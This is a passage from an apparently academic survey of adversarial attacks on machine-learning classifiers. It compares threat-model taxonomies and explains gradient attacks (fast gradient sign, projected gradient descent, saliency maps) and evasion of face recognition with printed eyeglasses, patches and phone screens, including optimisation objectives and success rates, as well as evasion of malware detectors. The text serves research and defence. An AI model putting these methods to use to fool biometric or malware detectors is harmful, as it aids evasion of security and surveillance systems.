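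The taxonomy also leaves unclear what the oracle attacker sees. Papernot and colleagues say that this attacker obtains "output classifications", but they define the network's output as a list of class probabilities. The difference affects the attacker's goals as well as their knowledge, because an attacker who sees only labels can't check whether they have reduced the network's confidence. The 2016 survey reports a hypothesis that attackers who see probabilities are only slightly weaker than white-box attackers. The 2018 published edition replaces this with the claim that such attackers can recover many details of the model.

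Neither axis limits how much of the input the attacker may change. The paper defines the attack as a search for the smallest change that works, and an experiment with human participants gives some idea of how large a change would be acceptable. When the attack altered less than about 14 per cent of the pixels, people identified the correct digit about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for unaltered images. Above that level, the figure fell to 71 per cent. An attacker who may alter half the pixels has an easier task than one who may alter 1 per cent, but both fall in the same cell of the grid if they have the same knowledge and goal.

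The taxonomy also omits the attacker's knowledge of any defence. Papernot and colleagues discuss a defence by Gu and Rigazio that uses a denoising autoencoder, a second network trained to remove disturbances from an input. They consider it unsuccessful because an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one larger network and attack that. To do this, the attacker must know about the autoencoder. Someone who had only the classifier's weights would be at the same "network architecture" level but might fail completely. Some later definitions do mention defences. For example, a black-box attacker in *Divided We Fall* (2025) doesn't know whether one is present.

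### The broader threat model of 2016

The 2016 survey by Papernot and colleagues covers machine learning in general, including training. It describes a threat model in terms of the attack surface and the attacker's capabilities and goals.

The attack surface is the set of points where someone could interfere with the system. In the survey's traffic-sign example, these points run from the sign to the car's brakes. An attacker could interfere with the input on its way to the model, corrupt the model, or tamper with its output. The 2015 grid starts at the network's input and omits most of these points.

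The survey then divides capabilities by phase. During training, an attacker may be able to read the data, inject new examples, modify existing ones or alter the learning algorithm, which the survey calls logic corruption. It divides attacks after training into white-box and black-box. It still tends to put attackers in a single order of strength. For example, it calls an insider who has an intrusion detector's model "strictly" stronger than an eavesdropper who sees only recorded network traffic, because the insider has much more information. That would follow only if the insider could also see the traffic, since having more information doesn't necessarily mean having everything the eavesdropper has.

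For goals, the survey adopts the standard trio from computer security:

- **Confidentiality** concerns keeping the model and its training data secret. The survey treats the privacy of the people in the data as a closely related fourth property.
- **Integrity** concerns whether outputs are correct, and an attacker violates it by inducing outputs of their choice. All four goals of the 2015 grid belong here.
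- **Availability** concerns whether people can get useful outputs or use the system at all. An attacker might violate it by showing a driverless car an image that makes it stop immediately.

These categories overlap. The survey mentions lowering a model's confidence under both integrity and availability, and says the two kinds of attack often use similar methods. An attack on confidentiality can also prepare for an attack on integrity, since an attacker who has extracted the model's parameters can use them to plan evasion.

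The survey's table of published attacks supports considering goals and knowledge together. In 2016 it listed several black-box attacks that caused misclassification but none that achieved source/target misclassification. The 2018 edition listed some that did. A goal that attackers with little knowledge cannot yet achieve may therefore become achievable once someone finds a better method.

The 2018 edition also adds a trust model, which assigns a level of trust to each group of people around a system. In a company that uses face recognition for logins, these groups include the IT department that runs the service, the vendor that built it, the employees who use it and outsiders who can influence its inputs. The trust model is useful because it makes an analyst consider how an attacker would get their knowledge. For example, a dishonest vendor may have the model's weights, while a dishonest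 employee may only be able to try logging in.

The edition is also more sceptical about secrecy, arguing that Barreno and colleagues' proposals to hide details of the model or part of the data conflict with Kerckhoffs's principles. Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

### Shifting definitions in a single survey

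White-box usually means that the attacker knows the architecture and parameters. Black-box usually means that the attacker doesn't know the parameters and works from outputs, similar data or both. Gray-box covers partial knowledge in between. The 2016 survey uses only the first two terms, and uses them inconsistently.

In Section III, which sets out the threat model, Papernot and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its original training data, even just a summary of the data. In Section V, on attacks against trained models, they reserve the term for attackers who know the model's internals, such as its parameters, and describe black-box access as the ability to query the model or collect a surrogate training dataset.

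The table of attacks in Section V has a column for access to training data, with "No" for all the white-box attacks and "Yes" for some of the black-box attacks. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Section III. It also makes the two sections harder to reconcile by supposing that Section III refers to the owner's own data and Section V to similar data from elsewhere.

Section III adds to the inconsistency by also listing access to the training data as the weakest attack on the training phase, since an attacker can use the data to build a substitute model. Someone who obtains a tenth of a spam filter's training messages and uses them to plan an evasion attack is a white-box attacker, a black-box attacker or an attacker on training, depending on which passage of the paper the reader follows.

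The 2018 edition resolves only part of this. Its opening remarks on attacks against trained models explain more clearly that a strong white-box attacker has the model's internals, a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results, and real attackers lie on a spectrum between them. But the earlier definition still counts some information about the original training data as white-box, while the table includes black-box attacks with access to training data. The discussion of black-box attacks also still includes an attack that used surrogate data to train a substitute for a PDF malware detector, which goes beyond submitting inputs and observing results.

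### The same attackers under other names

Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, took their threat model from the 2016 survey but defined "white-box" and "black-box" much more narrowly. Their white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including the training data, and their black-box attacker knows only its outputs, whether labels or confidence scores. An attacker who has the weights but not the training data fits neither definition. The paper improves on the 2015 grid by treating the size of the perturbation separately. It also distinguishes attacks that cause false alarms from those that cause missed detections, and attacks that calculate a change once from those that refine it repeatedly.

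Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, combine the 2016 threat model with Yuan and colleagues' categories. They describe the attack from the 2015 paper as white-box and say that the attacker has full knowledge of the training data, although that paper explicitly says the attack doesn't require this. The error seems to have come from defining "white-box" to include knowledge of the training data, which makes every white-box attack appear to need it.

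Chakraborty and colleagues keep the four goals and turn the three weaker attackers into types of black-box attack. The training-data attacker becomes "non-adaptive", the oracle attacker "adaptive" and the samples attacker "strict". These names preserve distinctions that most surveys lose, but Chakraborty and colleagues apply them inconsistently. They classify an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which extracts models from online services, as non-adaptive in a table and as strict in the text. The attacker there chooses which inputs to submit and sees the answers, which best fits the definition of adaptive.

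The meaning of gray-box is even less fixed. Pauling and colleagues use it for knowing the architecture but not the weights, a case missing from the 2015 grid. *Security-First AI* (2025) applies it to any partial knowledge, for example from open-source implementations or shared benchmarks. *FRAME* (2025) gives the example of access to the training distribution or to surrogate datasets. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) deliberately departs from earlier usage by classifying attacks that query the target as gray-box, so that only attacks prepared entirely on surrogate models are black-box. This has some logic, because a query does extract information from the target. But most of the literature calls query attacks black-box, so a reader could easily compare black-box results that assume different access to the target.

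The table applies the definitions to three attackers, each of whom has nothing beyond what the column heading mentions.

| Source | Similar training data | Queries | Layers but not weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, 2015 | "Training data" | "Oracle" | No level |
| Papernot and colleagues, 2016, Section III | White-box if it is part of the owner's data | Black-box | White-box |
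| Papernot and colleagues, 2016, Section V | Black-box | Black-box | White-box |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Non-adaptive black-box | Adaptive black-box | No category |
| *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* | Black-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| *FRAME* | Gray-box | Black-box | Gray-box |

Suciu and colleagues consider the existing definitions too rigid. They replace the levels with four separate dimensions, abbreviated FAIL: the features the attacker can read, their knowledge of the learning algorithm, the training instances available to them, and their leverage, meaning the features they can change. The first three resemble Biggio and Roli's list of components, while leverage adds capability. Suciu and colleagues also specify constraints such as the maximum number of queries.

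Their example of a realistic target is a commercial malware detector with a publicly known architecture, private training data, and both known features (such as the system calls a program makes) and secret ones (such as its reputation score). An attacker targeting this detector doesn't fit any of the five levels from 2015 but is easy to describe along the four dimensions.

Suciu and colleagues used the FAIL dimensions to check what published attacks had left unstated. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, specify that their attacker knows the model and its parameters. The training instances are irrelevant because the attack doesn't use them. But Carlini and Wagner don't discuss knowledge of the features, so the reader has to infer that the attacker knows them all. FAIL also leaves something unstated, because none of its four dimensions covers whether the attacker sees scores or only labels.

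## Dodging and impersonation as attack goals

Dodging and impersonation both amount to inequalities between class scores. Write s_k(x) for the score that the classifier gives class k on input x, and let a be the attacker's true class and t the target's. A changed input x′ achieves

- **dodging** if s_k(x′) > s_a(x′) for at least one class k other than a;
- **impersonation** of t if s_t(x′) > s_k(x′) for every class k other than t.

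In Papernot and colleagues' 2015 taxonomy, dodging is misclassification, and impersonation covers both of the targeted goals.

Suppose a face recognizer knows three people, A, B and C, and A is the attacker. On A's unaltered photo, the scores are 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and any two people's weight vectors are 2 apart in L2 distance. Moving the input by one unit can therefore change the gap between two people's scores by at most 2, because the weights for that gap are the difference between their weight vectors. B's score is 2 below A's, so dodging requires moving the input a distance of 2/2 = 1. C's score is 4 below A's, so impersonating C requires a distance of at least 4/2 = 2.

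It requires no larger a change than that, because B doesn't outscore C. The table's scores assume that the three weight vectors also add up to zero. "Towards C" means the direction in which C's score rises fastest relative to A's.

| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 unit towards B | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 units towards C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 units towards C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

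After 2 units of movement, all three people have the same score, and any further movement gives C the highest. Real networks aren't linear, but if the classifier always picks the person with the highest score, impersonation can never require a smaller change than dodging, because every successful impersonation is also a dodge.

### Acceptance thresholds

Most owners of face-recognition systems don't want the highest score to win regardless of how weak it is. They set an acceptance threshold, and the system answers "unknown" if no score reaches it. In the example, softmax gives A a probability of 0.87 on the unaltered photo. If the system requires 0.85 before it names anyone, the distances change considerably:

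| What the attacker wants | No threshold | Threshold of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be named as A | 1 | 0.07 |
| To be accepted as B or C | 1 | 1.9 |
| To be accepted as C | 2 | 3.2 |

The threshold makes impersonation harder but makes avoiding recognition almost trivial. A result of "unknown" is enough for someone hiding from a surveillance camera, but not for an intruder at a locked gate, who must be identified as someone the gate accepts but may not care whom. A threat model for a system with a threshold should therefore specify whether the attacker wants to be labeled "unknown", identified as any accepted person, or identified as a particular one.

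### Verification and open-set identification

A phone that unlocks for its owner performs one-to-one verification, comparing the face at the camera with a single stored reference. A network turns each photo into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that photos of the same person have embeddings that are close together. The system accepts the face if the similarity between the two embeddings reaches a threshold. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In this setting, impersonation means that the similarity to the target's reference reaches the threshold, and dodging means that the similarity to the attacker's own reference falls below it. An attack can achieve either goal without the other.

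For example, suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the attacker's and target's embeddings are at right angles. Turning the attacker's embedding 24 degrees towards the target's raises their similarity to 0.41, which is enough for impersonation. The turned embedding still has a similarity of 0.91 to the attacker's own reference, and dodging would take a turn of about 67 degrees. Impersonation therefore takes the smaller turn here, unlike in the three-person example. It isn't necessarily easier in practice, because the angle between embeddings doesn't measure how much the photo has to change, but an impersonator can clearly remain recognizable.

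Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, found that images which impersonate a target often fail to dodge. They tested how often images from seven existing impersonation methods also dodged, using thresholds that falsely accept 0.1 per cent of strangers. Against the network used to compute them, the images dodged 48.5 to 99.8 per cent of the time. Against other networks (the black-box setting), they dodged at most 18.2 per cent of the time and sometimes never. These percentages include images that also failed to impersonate, but those images don't account for all the failures to dodge. One method impersonated the target in 25.6 per cent of black-box attempts on average, while its dodging rates against the two unseen networks were 2.2 and 18.2 per cent.

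Zhou and colleagues attribute this to such images lying only just inside the target's boundary on the surrogate model. Another network's boundaries are in slightly different places, so the image may still match the target there without having moved far enough from the attacker. Their method removes the smallest changes from an impersonation image and uses the freed pixels for dodging, which raised black-box dodging success to as much as 37.5 per cent without reducing average impersonation success. The improvement matters to a criminal who wants the police to identify somebody else, but not to a phone thief, because the phone never checks whether the face matches the thief's.

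Open-set identification compares a face with everyone in a gallery and allows for the possibility that the person isn't there. If the system returns only the best match above a threshold, an impersonator has to make the target's record reach the threshold and outrank every other record. An attacker who wants to avoid being named can either keep their own record's score below the threshold or make another person's record rank higher. If the system shows an operator every match above the threshold, the attacker has to keep that score below the threshold, because an outranked record still appears on the list.

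A larger gallery also helps an intruder who will accept any identity, while for one who needs a particular identity, it adds people the system could match them with instead. Suppose each comparison with a stranger has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false match, independently of the others. A visitor compared with 1,000 people then has a 63 per cent chance of matching at least one of them without attacking the system.

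### Printed eyeglasses

Someone attacking a face-recognition camera controls their own appearance but not the image the camera produces. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues tested whether an attacker could still dodge and impersonate by wearing eyeglass frames with a printed pattern. They chose glasses partly because people often wear them, so a guard is unlikely to become suspicious.

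The attacker gains access to the system only after it has been trained, so can't poison it, but knows the classification algorithm and the feature space. Most of the experiments are white-box, and an extension covers an attacker with only query access.

The study used three networks, the largest of which recognized 2,622 celebrities. Sharif and colleagues built the other two from its first 37 layers, one to recognize ten people and the other 143, because testing the glasses required networks trained to recognize the wearers. A network not trained on a wearer will always give a wrong name, with or without the glasses, so a wrong name would not show that the glasses worked.

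To impersonate target t, the attacker looks for a pattern r that solves

minimize [sum over the attacker's photos x of loss(x + r, t)] + 0.15·TV(r) + 0.25·NPS(r).

The loss is small when the network strongly favours the target, t. A dodging attacker instead maximizes the loss for their own class. Summing the loss over many photos makes the pattern work across small changes in pose. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and keeping it low makes the pattern smooth enough for a camera to capture. The non-printability score (NPS) is high when the pattern contains colours that the printer can't reproduce. Gradient descent then uses the network's parameters to adjust the colours step by step. A run of 300 steps took about four and a half hours on a laptop, and each pair of frames cost about 22 US cents to print.

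In digital tests, attackers who could change any pixel of the face succeeded at both dodging and impersonation every time against the largest network. The average change was only 1.7 units per pixel, whereas printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, so these attacks would almost certainly fail in the physical world. Attackers who could change only the eyeglass frames, about 6.5 per cent of the image, still dodged all three networks every time. They impersonated randomly chosen targets in every attempt against the two smaller networks and in 91.67 per cent against the largest. Sharif and colleagues suspect that some attempts failed because the largest network distinguishes 2,622 people, so other people's classes sometimes lie between the attacker and the target.

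Three of the four authors then wore the printed glasses. Dodging succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of images in five of the six tests. In the sixth, the first author couldn't fool the ten-person network at all with the normal frames. He was the only person in its training photos who had worn glasses, which may have made the network associate glasses with him. Larger frames, covering 10 per cent of the image, raised his success rate to 80 per cent.

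Impersonation was much less consistent:

| People known to the network | Wearer | Target | Success | Success with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Third author | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 | Second author | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 | First author | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 | Third author | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Second author | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
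| 143 | First author | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The thresholds were 0.85 for the ten-person network and 0.90 for the larger one, and both still accepted about 92 per cent of genuine users. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a one-in-six success rate may be enough against a gate that allows unlimited attempts. That is reasonable for a gate without a threshold, but the threshold reduced success to zero in both low-scoring cases.

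These tests show that the attack can work in the physical world, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how often it would. Only three people wore the glasses, and they stood at a fixed distance from the camera with neutral expressions, in a room without exterior windows. Sharif and colleagues also didn't test whether bystanders would notice the glasses.

### The test on Face++

For the black-box extension, Sharif and colleagues used Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that trains a model on photos its customers upload. They uploaded the photos used to train the ten-person network. For each query, the service returned only the three most likely people, with confidence scores whose exact meaning it didn't explain. Randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge it on several images, so the researchers concentrated on impersonation.

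Their method started with 25 random patterns and adjusted them according to the target's rank and score. If the target wasn't among the top three, the attacker couldn't tell whether a change had helped, so the attacker tried to impersonate someone who was, hoping this would bring the real target into the top three.

All four impersonations succeeded in each of three runs:

| Person in the photo | Target | Average queries |
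|---|---|---|
| Clive Owen | Third author | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Second author | 134 |
| A 33-year-old woman | First author | 25 |
| The same woman | Clive Owen | 59 |

Face++ allowed 50,000 free queries a month, so its limit would not have stopped any of these attacks. But the ten-person gallery made the task much easier, since each response included the top three matches, almost a third of the possible targets. With thousands of people enrolled, a target might never appear in the top three. Sharif and colleagues also added the glasses digitally instead of wearing them in front of a camera, so this experiment doesn't establish that a physical black-box attack would work.

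They also tried to stop Viola–Jones, a widely used face detector, from finding a face at all. This succeeded digitally on 19 of 20 photos, and on all 20 once they added accessories such as wigs and winter hats. They treat this as a separate goal, invisibility, because the recognizer never gets a face to classify. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) blurs this distinction by describing dodging as an attempt to avoid detection.

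### More convincing glasses

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to design the glasses. It learned to produce designs that fooled both the face recognizer and a second network trained to distinguish them from real ones. The attacker had the same knowledge and access as in the white-box experiments of 2016.

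Before the researchers added pictures of people in glasses to the training data, glasses with non-adversarial designs dodged a 143-person network 27 per cent of the time but impersonated a chosen person less than 0.01 per cent of the time. A dodging experiment therefore needs a control with harmless glasses much more than an impersonation experiment does.

Three wearers tested the new designs against four networks retrained in this way. On average, dodging succeeded in 97 per cent of video frames, up from 67 per cent with the 2016 method, and impersonation in about 70 per cent, up from 31 per cent. The impersonation average is inflated because the researchers chose another random target when an attempt failed, and tried 22 targets to obtain 12 results. An attacker who needed to impersonate one particular person would probably do considerably worse. Even among the 12 results, one fooled the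 network in only 3 per cent of frames, and in 4 no frame reached the confidence threshold.

The follow-up also addressed some of the earlier study's limits. Designs trained for varied lighting had average success rates of 96 per cent for dodging and 61 per cent for impersonation, in light ranging from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop. The 301 participants in a survey judged 47 per cent of the new designs to be real, compared with 61 per cent of the genuine designs and about a third of those made by the 2016 method.

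Dodging designs could also work for people whose photos were not used in training. In a digital test, the researchers produced ten pairs of glasses by training on photos of 100 people. For more than 90 per cent of the remaining people, at least one pair worked. The physical dodging attacks transferred less well between architectures, with 20 to 52 per cent of successful frames also fooling a network of the other type.

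### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made dodging possible with much less knowledge. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a grey forehead patch designed using only similarity scores from ArcFace, a widely used face-recognition model. The search took roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries. Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera. ArcFace misidentified them in 63 to 72 per cent of frames, and FaceNet, which the attacker had never queried, did so in 92 to 99 per cent.

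FaceNet's higher error rate seems to be due in large part to its sensitivity to anything covering the forehead. In digital tests, a plain grey rectangle was enough to dodge FaceNet 16 to 24 per cent of the time, and a patch showing another person's forehead was enough 64 to 68 per cent of the time. These controls succeeded against ArcFace at most 6 per cent of the time, so the ArcFace result is better evidence that the optimized pattern works.

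A phone screen can replace the printed patch. Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, computed patterns on three open models, including ArcFace, and displayed them on a phone held near the mouth. Five volunteers tested them on a commercial camera whose internals the researchers didn't know, with 125 trials for each method. The camera failed to identify the volunteer correctly in 48 or 56 per cent of trials, depending on the version of the attack, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for three earlier attacks. The researchers report that a blank screen or random pattern didn't prevent correct recognition, so covering the mouth wasn't enough by itself. They also tested Face++, where their patterns lowered the average similarity to between 0.755 and 0.777, from about 0.79 for the earlier attacks. Without an acceptance threshold, we can't tell from these scores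 whether anyone would have dodged Face++.

Impersonating a chosen person still looks difficult for an attacker who knows nothing about the model. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used an angled sheet of glass to reflect a target's face from a tablet over the attacker's face. The method requires no queries or surrogate model. They tested five open models on videos of 100 identities, but showed the attackers' faces on a laptop screen instead of using live people.

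With thresholds set to a false-match rate of 5 per cent, the models accepted the chosen target in 0.47 to 9.30 per cent of frames. At a rate of 1 per cent, the range was 0 to 7.26 per cent. Both thresholds are loose enough that some matches would occur without any attack. At the 1 per cent setting, three of the five models accepted the target in more than 1 per cent of frames, while ArcFace and another model, MagFace, never did. The comparison with the false-match rates is rough because those rates came from different photos and some video frames had a weak reflection or none.

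Fitzsimmons and Czajka's highest figure for accepted impostors is 32.75 per cent of frames, for ArcFace at the 5 per cent setting. In most of those frames, ArcFace accepted a match to a third person whose face was in neither image. At the 1 per cent setting, it accepted a match to a third person in 13.46 per cent of frames and to the chosen target in none. An intruder could use those matches to pass a gate that admits anyone in the gallery, but not to unlock a particular person's phone.

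## Knowing the architecture and parameters

An attacker who has a classifier's architecture and parameters can run a private copy of it and calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each feature affects a score. Sharif and colleagues used the gradient to design their white-box eyeglasses, and most of the strongest evasion attacks depend on it.

### Calculating the gradient

The toy detector scores a file as g(x) = 2·x1 + x2 − 4, so its gradient at every input is (2, 1), the detector's weights.

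In a neural network the gradient varies from input to input, and the attacker has to calculate it layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and a bias, and applies its activation function to the total. To find how fast a unit's output changes with a given pixel, the attacker multiplies the rate at which each incoming number changes with that pixel by its weight and adds the results. The attacker then multiplies this sum by the slope of the activation function at the unit's current total. Repeating this from the first layer to the last gives the rate at which each class score changes with the pixel. The attacker needs the weights at every layer, and also the biases, because the slopes depend on them.

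Papernot and colleagues call this table of rates the forward derivative. They demonstrate it on a tiny network that they trained to output 1 when both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0.11 at (1, 0.37) to 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although the correct answer is still 0 because 0.43 rounds to 0. The output's sensitivity to the second input peaks sharply in this region and is low wherever either input is near 0, so an attacker with the gradient knows where a small change is worth trying.

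### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014, moves every feature by the same amount ε in whichever direction helps. To lower a score g, the attacker computes

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇g(x)),

where ∇g(x) is the gradient and "sign" replaces each positive number in it with 1 and each negative number with −1. Against a classifier with many classes, the attacker usually works with the gradient of the loss instead of a single score.

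On the toy detector, a step of 1 takes (3, 1) to (2, 0), where the score is 0 and the detector accepts the file. For a linear score, this kind of step lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3 here, and no other change with the same L∞ budget lowers it more. With many features, the sum can be large even if each weight is tiny. If an image has 784 pixels and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001, but changing all of them by 0.1 in the right directions moves it by 0.784.

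Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, point out that the fast gradient sign method was designed to show how linear neural networks are, not to be a high-quality attack. It uses the gradient at the starting point for the whole step, which can fail when the gradient changes along the way. Suppose a detector uses the score 2·x1 + |x2 − 0.5| − 4.25. At (3, 1) the score is 2.25 and the gradient is (2, 1), so a single step of 1 in each coordinate leads to (2, 0). This moves x2 past 0.5 to a point just as far away on the other side, so the score falls only to 0.25 and the detector still flags the file.

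Projected gradient descent avoids this by taking small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

x_next = P(x_now − α·sign(∇g(x_now))).

Here α is the step size, and the projection P moves any feature that exceeds the budget back to its limit. With steps of 0.25, x2 falls to 0.5 after two steps and stays there, because moving it either way would raise the score. After four steps the file is at (2, 0.5) with a score of −0.25, and the detector accepts the file. A fifth step would take x1 to 1.75, which is 1.25 from its starting value, so the projection returns it to 2.

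*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses between 100 and 10,000 optimization iterations and argues that the choice of optimizer matters far less than using an iterative method.

Nonlinear classifiers looked much safer than linear ones until researchers attacked them with gradients. Biggio and Roli recall that when Šrndić and Laskov tried to evade a nonlinear PDF malware detector in 2013, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025 per cent of the malicious files. They suspected that the detector was robust because its nonlinear transformation was hard to invert. Biggio and colleagues realized that an attacker doesn't need to invert it, because the gradient gives the direction in which the score falls fastest. They used this method to evade both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that such PDF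 detectors were vulnerable.

### The saliency-map attack

The fast gradient sign method changes every feature a little. The attack that Papernot and colleagues published alongside their 2015 taxonomy instead changes a few features as much as possible, which suits an attacker with an L0 budget. To make a network classify one handwritten digit as another, it repeats these steps:

1. For each pixel, calculate how fast the target class's score rises as the pixel's intensity rises (α), and how fast the other classes' scores rise in total (β).
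2. Add up α and β for each pair of pixels. Among the pairs with a positive α and a negative β, choose the one for which α × |β| is largest.
3. Set both pixels to full intensity and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the network now chooses the target class, or if the attack has used up its allowance of pixels.

The saliency map consists of the values of α × |β|. Papernot and colleagues search for pairs of pixels because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In their example, one pixel has an α of 5 but a β of 0.1, which is slightly too high, and another has a β of −6 but an α of −0.5. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have an α of 4.5 and a β of −5.9. They also take the rates from the layer before the softmax, because the softmax makes the rates too extreme to be useful.

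The attack targeted all nine wrong classes for each of 30,000 digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. It could change at most 14.5 per cent of the 784 pixels. It succeeded 97.10 per cent of the time, and the successful attempts changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32. Each took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7 per cent of the time.

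The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The researchers tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that difficult pairs of original and target digits needed more changes to leave the original class. After that, the remaining distance to the target was similar for all pairs.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from small greyscale images, and by 2017 Carlini and Wagner considered both this attack and the fast gradient sign method too weak for testing defences. The 4 per cent figure also makes the changes seem smaller than they are. Each altered pixel goes to full intensity, so a change that is small in L0 can be as large as possible in L∞.

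### The algorithm or the architecture alone

An attacker may know that the toy detector adds up two weighted features and a constant, but not know the weights. The gradient consists of those weights, so the attacker doesn't know it either. A detector with weights 2 and −1 has the same architecture, but moving from (3, 1) to (2, 0) would lower its score by only 1, because reducing x2 raises that detector's score. An attacker who knows only a neural network's architecture can't compute its gradient either, because the calculation above starts with the first layer's weights.

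An attacker who knows only the architecture knows which form of surrogate to train, and one who also knows the learning algorithm knows how to train it. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, show what knowing the algorithm adds, using Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin checks an app for a long list of features, such as permission to send text messages, and adds up a weight for each one it finds. The weaker attacker knows the features, has a collection of similar apps, and estimates each weight separately as the share of malware that has the feature minus the share of benign apps that has it. The stronger attacker also knows that Drebin is a linear support vector machine, so they train one on the same apps and use its weights as their estimates.

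The two estimates can differ considerably. If a permission and the instruction that uses it always occur together, the weaker attacker gives each the full difference between malware and benign apps. A support vector machine would divide the weight between them, so removing only one feature would lower the score by less than the weaker attacker expects. The stronger attacker's weights are likely to be closer to Drebin's, but they are still estimates, and only an attacker with perfect knowledge has Drebin's actual gradient.

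### Knowledge of the defence

An attacker may have all of a classifier's weights without knowing that its owner has added a detector to reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors against three attackers:

- **Zero knowledge:** the attacker doesn't know that there is a detector and attacks the original classifier.
- **Perfect knowledge:** the attacker knows the detection method and the detector's parameters.
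- **Limited knowledge:** the attacker knows the method and how the owner trained the detector, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

When the detector is a separate model, all three attackers have the classifier's weights, so "limited" describes only their knowledge of the detector. The table gives results for three of the methods on handwritten digits. The sizes are average L2 distances, and the same attack on an undefended network needed a distance of 2.05.

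| Detection method | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge | Limited knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the network to recognize an extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% | All succeeded, size 2.26 | 98% succeeded, size 5.3 |
| Compare the input with training images, using the last hidden layer | Effective | Succeeded, size 3.81 | Succeeded, same size |
| Switch off random units and see whether the answer varies (dropout) | Caught 75% | 98% succeeded, size 3.68 | 98% succeeded, size 4.23 |

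In the first row, hiding the parameters more than doubled the change an attacker needed, but the detector contributed little to the increase. Without any detector, an attacker who lacked the parameters already needed changes of size 5.1.

The zero-knowledge results also depended heavily on the attack. One detector, which monitors the network's inner layers, caught 99 per cent of examples from the fast gradient sign and saliency-map attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81 per cent and raised false alarms on 28 per cent of ordinary images.

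Understanding why a detector works can be enough to defeat it. One detector looked for statistical patterns that were rare in ordinary images of digits, and it caught attackers who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner traced the patterns to the image borders, where pixels in this dataset are almost always blank. Adversarial examples had slightly non-blank borders, so an informed attacker might only have to leave the border alone. The detector didn't work at all on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs whose borders aren't blank.

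An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence after that defence has been completely specified. Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge attacks were adaptive, and on CIFAR-10 they evaded every detector with changes too small for a person to see. Dropout was the hardest to evade, because the attacker had to make changes about five times as large.

### The worst-case argument

These results suggest testing a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it. The usual argument for doing so has three steps:

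1. An attacker with full knowledge can carry out any attack that an attacker with less knowledge can.
2. Therefore, if no attack by a fully informed attacker succeeds, no attack by a less informed one succeeds either.
3. Therefore, the owner should test against the fully informed attacker, and a good result covers everyone else.

An attacker with full knowledge can do at least as well as a less informed one if both have the same goal and may make the same changes to the input, since the better-informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge. Full knowledge must also include everything the other attacker knows. The weights alone aren't enough, because the other attacker may have useful training data. Biggio and Roli's perfect-knowledge attacker meets this condition because they know the data, features, algorithm and parameters.

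A classifier that stops a fully informed attacker should also stop a less informed one, but failing against the fully informed attacker doesn't mean it will fail against everyone else. Demontis and colleagues think a real attacker is unlikely to obtain a detector's trained parameters, and they use the perfect-knowledge attack as an upper bound on the damage.

The argument can go wrong at the third step. The second step is about every possible attack, but a test runs only a few, and if those fail, someone may still find a better one. Carlini and Wagner write that if a white-box attack fails, "then a black-box attack will also fail", which is true for the best possible white-box attack but not for every white-box attack.

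A mathematical proof can close this gap. On the toy detector, an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.9 can lower the score by at most 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The file at (3, 1) starts with a score of 3, so the detector will flag it whatever the attacker knows. Such a proof is easy for two weights but much harder for a large network, so most evaluations of defences run attacks instead.

### When the white-box attack does worse

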